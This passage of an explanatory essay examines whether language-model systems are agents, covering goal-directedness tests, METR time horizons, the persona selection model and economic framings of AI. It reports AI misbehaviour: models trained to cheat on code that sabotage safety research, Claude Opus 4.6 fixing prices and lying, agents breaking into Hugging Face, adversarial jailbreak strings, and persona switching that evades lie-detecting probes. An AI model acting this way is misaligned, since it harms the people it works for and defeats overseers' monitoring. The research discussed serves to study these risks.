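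But random choice is a weak alternative to compare against. A model that merely imitated a competent programmer would score as highly as the programmer. Dennett would see no problem with this, since on his view having a goal is nothing more than behaving in this way. Anyone who thinks imitating an agent differs from being one needs another test.

The result also depends on the outcome measured. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because any fixed rule looks perfectly directed at producing its own output. They also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. A model's predictions have no effect on the training text during pretraining, but in the loop its commands change files and test results, so a goal could concern something outside its output.

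*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The choice of variables is a problem, as MacDermott and colleagues concede. But two people who disagree about whether the system "really" wants the test to pass can still agree on which outcome to measure and check how well it predicts the commands. So far the measure has had little practical use of this kind. MacDermott and colleagues tried it only on simple policies in a grid of 40 squares, and it requires running alternative policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for a large system.

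### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to exclude systems that suit a purpose by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse standing on ice in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slips the opposite way with a probability of 0.25. Heading right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, heading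 left becomes the better choice. If a mouse that has learned about the new ice still heads right, it was not choosing that direction in order to reach the cheese.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would still turn the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that designed it does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not, because its weights no longer change.

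The weights of a deployed language model do not change either, but this verdict does not carry over so simply. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to inform people. Language can also inform a language model. If a competent system reads in its instructions that the delete command now archives files and a new command erases them, it will switch commands without any change to its weights. It can also adapt to a change it discovers from a tool's result. Like a person, it will fail when it has no way to learn of the change.

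Experiments can test how reliably real systems adapt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) altered the environment of one such agent in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour held up under changes that left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It was less robust to objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. The formal version of Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't allow for such mixed results, because their proofs assume that an agent makes the best choice in every situation, which no language model does. The definition is more useful as a guide for designing experiments that measure degrees of success.

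### Predicting an expert and acting like one

An imitator of a goal-directed person can take the right action and still have false beliefs about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

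The model is a faultless predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens box 1, the model predicts the prize with certainty, and it is always right because this expert never opens the wrong box.

Now let the model choose. It still gives each box one half, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it reasons by Bayes' rule. With θ for the box that holds the prize and *a* for the box opened,

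P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

This equals 1 when θ = a. The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, although the real chance is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error lies in treating the choice as evidence. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, and the model's did not. The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that the action was set without knowledge of θ. It leaves the beliefs about the boxes as they were:

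P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

An agent can therefore learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

Something similar could happen whenever a model writes what a well-informed person would write. In human text, the sentence "I have checked the file and it is correct" usually follows an actual check. A model that writes the sentence without checking, then reads it back in its context, has the same kind of bad evidence as the model that picked box 1. The loop lets the model avoid this by opening the file first. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem disappears when the imitator sees everything the expert saw, because its choice then adds nothing to what it already knows.

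Training by interaction is another way to address the problem. The expert's records contain no frogs, so they don't show the model what to do after finding one. Suppose instead that the model learns by opening boxes itself, may open a second box, and earns a reward if it ends up with the prize. Half of its first choices reveal a frog. Opening the other box then always earns the reward, so training makes this response more likely. The model's first choice is still right only half the time, but it learns to recognize its own mistakes and recover from them. The K2 Team's reinforcement learning for search and tool use gives a model this kind of experience, because the model acts and then sees the results.

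Ortega and colleagues find that supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can teach a model to treat its actions as interventions, if the error signal is counterfactual. Such a signal reflects what an expert would have done in the situation the model has created. The training data must include the consequences of the model's own choices, which are absent when a model is pretrained on other people's text.

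### How much of their ability do models use?

A system may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0])

where *R_π* is the model's actual result, *R_0* the result of acting at random, and *R_c* the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong one that acts at random scores 0.

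Their tasks used blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. To find *R_c*, the researchers gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which blocks it would choose if it always measured that carefully. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average. If a model's measuring skill should give it towers of 17.3 centimetres and it builds towers of 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or 0.65.

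The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which tests how much effort a model puts into reasoning. In the third, the model also had to build the towers. The environment replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs on each task and subtask.

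Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and on some tasks the researchers could not be sure they fell short. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

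The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order mostly matched two other signs of persistence, including how readily a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. It was also distinct from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the arrangement.

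The test covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that post-training has taught to be brief may stop measuring in pursuit of brevity, and would then look less goal-directed than it is. The models tested are also old by now, and the study left out the reasoning models of the time because they often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. A model that relies on a measurement it made up is treating its own action as an observation.

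### What a general agent must contain

The experiments on taxi routes and planetary orbits showed that accurate prediction does not require a coherent world model. But Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment, with a success rate close enough to the best possible, its policy contains an approximate model of how that environment responds to actions. Someone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can recover this model without examining its internals.

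We can recover the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a command succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The agent chooses between two goals for the next 100 attempts, that at most *k* succeed or that more than *k* do, and its first move commits it to one. A competent agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. It will switch near 70, which reveals the probability it is acting on. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole model. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and can handle longer goals.

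The theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, where the agent can see the full state and every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of the state. The goals must also extend over more than one step, because an agent that cares only about the immediate result need not know what its actions lead to later.

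The theorem's demanding assumption is that the agent is general, meaning that it does well at all goals up to a certain length, including strange ones such as making a command succeed at most 50 times. The theorem does not apply to a system that repairs software very well but would fail most other goals in the same environment. It therefore does not show that any existing language model has a world model, and it gives no guarantee about the parts of the world where a system performs badly.

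People can also disagree about what "contain" means. The paper argues that an agent's activations must encode the world model because its policy is a function of them. This establishes that the information is there, but not that the network stores it in one place or consults it as a person consults a map. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models, yet it describes world modelling as missing from current work on language agents and trains a separate model to simulate their environments. If today's agents already met the theorem's conditions, they would already have world models.

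### Time horizons

It is easier to measure how long a task can be before the loop fails than to measure goals or world models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model with tools and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. On a typical curve, a model with a four-hour horizon might succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

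METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, GPT-5 reached 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, and in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", more than 270 times that of GPT-4. In the January table, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute for the stricter 80 per cent horizon, put the doubling time at about four months.

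METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, the upper end of the curve is mostly a guess, so the May figure is a lower bound. METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust, and it had added no newer horizon by the start of September. The current trend at the top of the range is therefore unknown, although nothing suggests that the earlier rise was an artefact.

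A long horizon is direct evidence of ability but only indirect evidence of agency. Still, a long horizon is hard to explain unless the system makes some use of feedback. If a task took 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected error ruined it, a model that succeeded half the time would need an error rate below 0.07 per cent per step. A system that notices errors in the results of its commands and fixes them can succeed as often with a much higher error rate. Such a system is adapting to the effects of its actions, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires, but a horizon cannot show how far this adaptation extends beyond the kinds of task that METR sets.

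### Is the agency a facade?

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think that all of this describes an appearance. They reserve the term "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, currently only living things. They call systems built on language models "agentic", meaning that these systems appear to pursue goals. Critics they cite say that these systems have no long-term plans of their own and no goals apart from their prompts. Gardner and Baulin argue that the systems only multiply large arrays of numbers, and that talk of beliefs and goals adds nothing to the mathematics and may mislead researchers about it.

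This is partly right, because users supply the main goal, and the system stops when the harness stops calling the model. It does not maintain itself as a bacterium does. But if agency requires self-production, no behaviour could show that a software system has it, and the claim that the agency is a facade follows from the definition alone. The appeal to arithmetic would also rule out agency in people, since an account of a person's neurons would not mention goals either. Attributing a goal to a system can improve predictions of what it will do, and MacDermott and colleagues' score measures that improvement.

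Everitt and colleagues put eight models in the same environment, with the same tools and command format, and found differences in goal-directedness that persisted across tasks. Because the harness was the same, those differences must have come from the models. But a model without a harness can only produce text. Lin writes of tool use, "The predictor is unchanged; the system is not." On this view, tests for agency should examine the combination of model, tools and loop. Whether the agent is best identified with the model or with a character it plays is a further question.

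Dependence on a prompt is also a matter of degree. An employee gets a goal from an employer but works out the steps alone. Similarly, a request to repair a program does not specify which lines to change. METR reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation went as far as breaking into Hugging Face's systems. So even if the critics are right that a system has no goals apart from its prompts, it can still have a good deal of agency in choosing the means.

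Gardner and Baulin also worry that calling software an agent lets the people behind it escape responsibility. The tests provide no grounds for that, because none of them concerns who should be held responsible for an action. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, the airline's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

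## Is the assistant a character that the model simulates?

The tests of agency apply to a model, its tools and the loop it runs in, taken together. On another account, the model is still a predictor, and the agent is a character in the text it predicts. A novelist can write about a scheming courtier without being a schemer, because the novelist only has to work out what such a person would do next. On this account, the user of a chatbot is talking to a character, and the model is more like the novelist.

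*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model completed, Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict such a story well, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic call the characters a model learns to simulate "personas". They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a persona, even if it would be a mistake to attribute them to the model itself.

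### From simulators to a single character

The idea is older than their post, and they don't claim it as their own. In 2022, Jacob Andreas argued that language models learn to model the agents who produce text. The essay "Simulators", published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbot behavior as role play. In "the void" (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that developers had invented an assistant with very little character and left the model to fill in the rest.

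On the simulator view, characters come and go with the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what would count as an individual mind in a language model, describes the newer account as adding a stable default character. Post-training makes the model favour this helpful character without eliminating the others.

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. On this view, post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. A base model can already simulate an assistant crudely. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues gave one a prompt containing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, so that the most likely continuation of a new conversation was a helpful reply. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training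 changes what the Assistant is like, but that the model still simulates it as a character.

They admit that they have no precise definition of a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. On this definition, pretraining would teach a model about personas because working out who is speaking makes the next token easier to predict. But the paper describes the finished assistant as made of fragments from many speakers, so "selection" is a loose word for what post-training does.

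### A training example as evidence

Marks and colleagues spell out the second claim in the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, *the persona selection model*. Pretraining leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. In symbols, for an input *x*, a response *y* and a possible character *c*,

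P(c | x, y) = P(y | x, c) P(c) / Σ_c′ P(y | x, c′) P(c′)

This has the same form as the Bayesian reading of reinforcement learning, except that the hypotheses are about who is speaking.

The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. In one of their examples, a user wants help with a telehealth app, and the code in the answer loads insurance data with a Python function documented as unsafe for untrusted data. After this training, the models also generated statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

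An invented example shows how the formula would explain it. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 94 per cent that the Assistant is competent and honest, 5 per cent that it is careless and 1 per cent that it is malicious. The competent character puts a security hole in 1 per cent of its programs, the careless one in 30 per cent and the malicious one in 90 per cent. After one insecure answer, the probabilities are 28 per cent for competent, 45 per cent for careless and 27 per cent for malicious. After two, they are 1, 35 and 64 per cent. A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects, so the effect spreads beyond code.

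If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would supply it, so the answer doesn't change the probability of any of them. Consistent with this, researchers found that the broad misalignment did not appear when they trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, a technique they call inoculation prompting.

Anthropic found the same pattern in a case closer to ordinary training. Its summary post *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Asking Claude to cheat during the training removed the desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

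Other experiments changed different facts about the character. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. This is the result we should expect if training supplies evidence about a character, because a plain description should then work as well as a sample of the character's speech.

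### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained rather than malicious, so if Betley's models had stayed well behaved, supporters of the theory could have cited those programmers and claimed another success. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

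Marks and colleagues replied that the flaws in the training code were too blatant to pass for ordinary carelessness. They estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file when nobody had asked for that. They also said that the theory predicts only that malicious behaviour will become more common than before the training.

With the invented numbers, carelessness is the most likely explanation after one insecure answer, as the reader says. Malice overtakes it after the second because the malicious character, though rarer, writes insecure code almost every time. After ten insecure answers, the formula gives the malicious character a probability above 99.9 per cent. Betley's models trained on far more examples than that, yet Marks and colleagues acknowledge that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in such models. Evidently, not every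 example in real training counts as independent evidence. Without a rule for how much each one counts, the theory can predict the direction of a change but not its size.

Another reader questioned how the theory accounts for new abilities, since no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling tools, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Marks and colleagues allow for this by saying that the model learns a new fact about the Assistant, that it knows the format. This is reasonable, but it means that post-training can extend a character beyond the original range, and the theory doesn't yet specify how far.

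Two experiments come closer to the test the first reader wanted, because they changed the characters and then looked at the Assistant. Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to a model's pretraining data, and the finished assistant behaved correspondingly worse or better. *Story Imprinting* (2026), published seven months after the Anthropic post, fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. This supports the idea that a model represents the Assistant and human characters in overlapping ways. The result fits the formula less well, because a careful reasoner who read a story about a greedy merchant would not conclude that the Assistant was greedy.

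### Personas in the activations

Researchers have also looked for personas inside the networks. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training that produced emergent misalignment, and found that several had become more active. The one that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. The training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model could already represent.

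Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait they found a persona vector, a direction in the activations that separates responses with the trait from responses without it. If *h* is the activations at some layer and *v* is the vector, replacing *h* with

h + a·v

for a positive number *a* makes the model show more of the trait, and a negative *a* makes it show less. A change in the instructions, a few examples in the prompt and further training can all move the activations along the same direction. Training may therefore change the Assistant in much the way that an instruction to play a different part would.

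These directions form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in OLMo-3, an openly published model, within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the model after post-training. The study covered only four traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions, which probes could read from base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned models.

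Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant is near one end, close to helpful professional characters. When they pushed the activations away from that end, models seemed to stop identifying themselves as AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, caused a smaller shift the same way. The axis also exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. This is the most direct evidence that post-training built the Assistant out of existing characters.

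The reuse of features from pretraining is weaker evidence that the Assistant is only a character. Marks and colleagues warn that these features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. A model that had aims of its own and used the Assistant as a disguise would also presumably represent deception with the concept it had learned from human text, because building a second one would be wasteful. Shared features therefore show where the model's concepts came from without establishing who or what is using them.

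### Mistakes that no character would make

Chatbots sometimes behave as if they were human, which is easy to explain if the model is drawing on human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Chatbots also sometimes behave like characters from fiction. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a line about hiding a secret goal, and the model named the goal as "making paperclips", a stock example in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded that goal.

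Other behaviour does not seem to fit any character. For example, models that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited ability of the model that simulates the character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better, but is still writing a character either way. Marks and colleagues say that only something like the novelist using the numbers in the dialogue to send readers a coded message would count against the theory.

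This reply works for the miscounted letters in "strawberry", where the use of tokens is a separate reason to think the model lacked the ability. If this explanation is right, any other character the same model plays, such as a spelling teacher, should miscount the letters too.

The reply is much less convincing for another of their examples. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first reasoned that it was, then answered that it was incorrect, and then that it was correct. The model cannot have lacked the ability, since it had just written the right answer. Marks and colleagues guess that it was trying to reconcile two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple questions like this. They offer no independent evidence for the second belief. A habit left over from training, with no character behind it, would explain the behaviour equally well.

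They also discuss strings of near-gibberish that Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) found by automated search, which cause models to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that such a string exploits a bug in the model that simulates the character. The strings work partly because the search looks for ones that make the response begin with something like "Sure", and a character who has begun to comply is likely to continue. But one reader asked why a string doesn't count as changing the character instead of corrupting the simulation, and the example doesn't rule that out.

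*R²A* (2026), a paper on getting models to play assigned roles, divides the process in a way that makes the weakness easier to see. Written as a sum, its formula is

π(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where *q* is the probability that the model selects the persona *z*, and *P* is the probability that it produces the response *y* when playing that persona. If a response suits some familiar character, a supporter of the theory can attribute it to the selection. If it suits no character, the supporter can blame the performance. Used this freely, the two parts could accommodate any behaviour at all.

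The theory becomes testable again if researchers measure the performance separately. They could ask a dozen characters played by Claude Haiku 4.5 the question about 3 + 5. If all of them contradicted themselves, the fault would lie in the performance. If only the Assistant did, the theory's supporters would need to find a character in human writing who denies true sums and then takes it back. They would have trouble finding one, so the failure would look like something post-training had created.

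### Is there an agent behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant explains much of a chatbot's behaviour, but not that it explains all of it. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations to cut costs. This behaviour was goal-directed, and Marks and colleagues ask whether the goals belonged to the Assistant or to something else.

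At one extreme is the operating system view. In this view, the model is like a simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no aims of its own, so it doesn't control the Assistant to achieve them, just as the laws of physics don't control people for a purpose. If this is right, developers can make a chatbot safe by giving the Assistant good intentions.

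At the other extreme is the view that the model is an agent with aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. A popular image of this view is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. A model like this could stop playing the Assistant in unfamiliar circumstances, and no study of the Assistant's personality would reveal what the model might do then.

The intermediate possibilities are easier to connect to actual training. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism, which Marks and colleagues call a router, that changes persona whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then work towards holding the user's attention, even though no persona wanted to. A LessWrong reader raised ChatGPT-4o as an open question for the persona account in general. Some of its interactions with users seemed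 "parasitic" in a way that the pretraining text plausibly never contained, and the reader thought the model had learned a lot about maximising engagement during post-training. A router is one way that could happen, though the reader did not propose it.

A router could also make a model deceptive without any of its characters lying. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. One reader proposed training a probe to detect lying by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects this kind of switch. If it did not, monitoring the Assistant's honesty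 would miss some deception.

Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because we might expect a model with aims of its own to pursue them outside conversations too.

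The other observation points the opposite way. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text, written in the user's voice, in which a coin toss decides the model's task. It will get a harmless probability problem if the coin lands heads and be asked to plan the poisoning of a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which task. The model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50 per cent.

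A fair coin is equally likely to land on either side, so the finished model was no longer estimating what would come next, even in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This rules out the strictest operating system view, in which the model is still a pure predictor after post-training. It does not establish that there is a shoggoth, because three explanations fit the coin tosses. The model itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits might have spread to every voice the model produces, or the model might have learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think the present evidence is enough to choose among them.

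### What more post-training might do

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that most of a chatbot's agency comes from personas. First, post-training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, though researchers still dispute how far reinforcement learning adds abilities. Second, a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to act like a helpful person, so training should adapt it before building a new one. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms.

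Both reasons weaken if post-training grows. Reinforcement learning can produce agency without personas, since AlphaZero started from random weights and never saw a human game. The tendency towards personas also depends on the tasks being ones that a helpful person could plausibly do. Human writing would contain few useful examples for a model that learned to run hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings. Marks and colleagues say that the theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but this is only their impression.

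*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, argues that some of what reinforcement learning builds has little to do with character. A model can reason by writing an answer, writing "wait", writing a different answer, then picking the best. The mechanisms this requires, for avoiding repetition and comparing each answer with the question, work the same way whichever character is speaking. A persona can still affect which answers the model considers and which one it picks. For example, a friendly robot fetching coffee would reject a plan that involved kicking a baby out of the way. The post's larger concern is AI far more capable than any human, because the training text contains no real example of such a being with good values for post-training to select. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another replied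 that traits developed earlier in training would probably persist as the model improved.

In the discussion of the Anthropic post, a reader described another way the account could fail. Heavy reinforcement learning might gradually distort the Assistant, for example by stretching its idea of honesty until convenient falsehoods no longer counted as lies. The distinction between the model and its character would then begin to break down, even though no hidden agent had taken over. Marks and colleagues suggested that the result and the original Assistant would be like the forelimbs of two different mammals, which share an origin but have very different forms. People would be less and less able to predict the Assistant's behaviour from what they know about human characters.

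## Do "cheap prediction", "cultural technology" and "normal technology" still describe AI in use?

Economists can describe AI by what it supplies to the people who use it, without settling what a model is or who the Assistant is. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto argued that AI supplies cheap prediction while people supply the judgment. Other researchers call AI a "cultural technology", like print and bureaucracies, or a "normal technology", like electricity. All three descriptions leave people in control of the decisions that matter, so an obvious test is whether they fit systems that work for hours towards a goal.

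### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction broadly, as using known information to generate new information. Under this definition, naming the person in a photograph counts as prediction, even though it isn't about the future. In their book *Prediction Machines*, they say that prediction matters because it is a hidden input to so many decisions.

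A decision-maker chooses an action *x* without knowing the state of the world, θ. The result is a payoff u(x, θ). A prediction *s* changes the probabilities of the states, and the best action is the one that achieves

max_x Σ_θ P(θ | s) · u(x, θ)

Agrawal and his co-authors use "judgment" to mean the work of figuring out the payoffs in a decision. They assume this work takes time and effort, whereas textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as given.

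Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. Let *p* be the predicted probability that the payment is legitimate. Let *G* be what the bank gains by approving a legitimate payment instead of refusing it, and *L* what it loses by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should approve if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a fraud costs the bank $100. A legitimate payment earns it a $2 fee, and refusing one costs it $8 in lost goodwill, so *G* is 10 and the threshold is 91 per cent. For a customer whose goodwill is worth $38, *G* is 40 and the threshold falls to 71 per cent. If a payment is 85 per cent likely to be legitimate, the bank should refuse it from the first customer and approve it from the second. A better fraud detector would improve the estimate of *p*, but it would not measure what a customer's goodwill is worth.

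The same division applies to medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues reply that reading a scan is only prediction. Someone must still weigh the harm of an unnecessary biopsy against that of a missed cancer, though they leave open whether that person will be a radiologist.

### Why cheaper prediction can make judgment more valuable

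Agrawal and his co-authors also model how prediction and judgment affect each other's value. Suppose a shop can either repeat last summer's stock, which earns 10, or try a new range. In a hot summer the new range earns either 15 or nothing, and nobody has worked out which. The same is true in a cold summer, and all the possibilities are equally likely.

With a perfect weather forecast but no judgment, the shop still expects to earn only 7.5 from the new range, so it keeps the old stock and earns 10. With judgment but no forecast, it switches only if the new range would sell in both kinds of summer. There is a one in four chance of that, so it earns 11.25 on average. With both, it switches whenever the new range suits the coming summer, and earns 12.5 on average. Judgment is therefore worth 1.25 without the forecast and 2.5 with it.

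This assumes that judgment costs the shop nothing. If working out the payoffs for one kind of summer causes a delay that costs the shop 20 per cent of its earnings, judgment isn't worth the delay even with the forecast, and the forecast is worth nothing. If the delay costs about 7 per cent, the forecast adds 1.58. If judgment is instant, the forecast adds only 1.25, because a shop that can easily work out both cases has less need to know which one is coming. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result that better prediction and better judgment raise each other's value until judgment becomes very good, after which they are substitutes. The popular version of the economic claim usually leaves out that they become substitutes.

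A more serious limitation is that the model assumes only people can exercise judgment. The justification in 2019 was that, outside simple closed environments, no AI could work out what a person valued. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has since turned part of that problem into predicting preferences. A bank could also train a network to estimate how customers react to a refusal. But the network could not estimate how much annoyance the bank should accept to prevent one more fraud unless people had already made similar choices it could learn from.

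### When the system chooses the trade-offs

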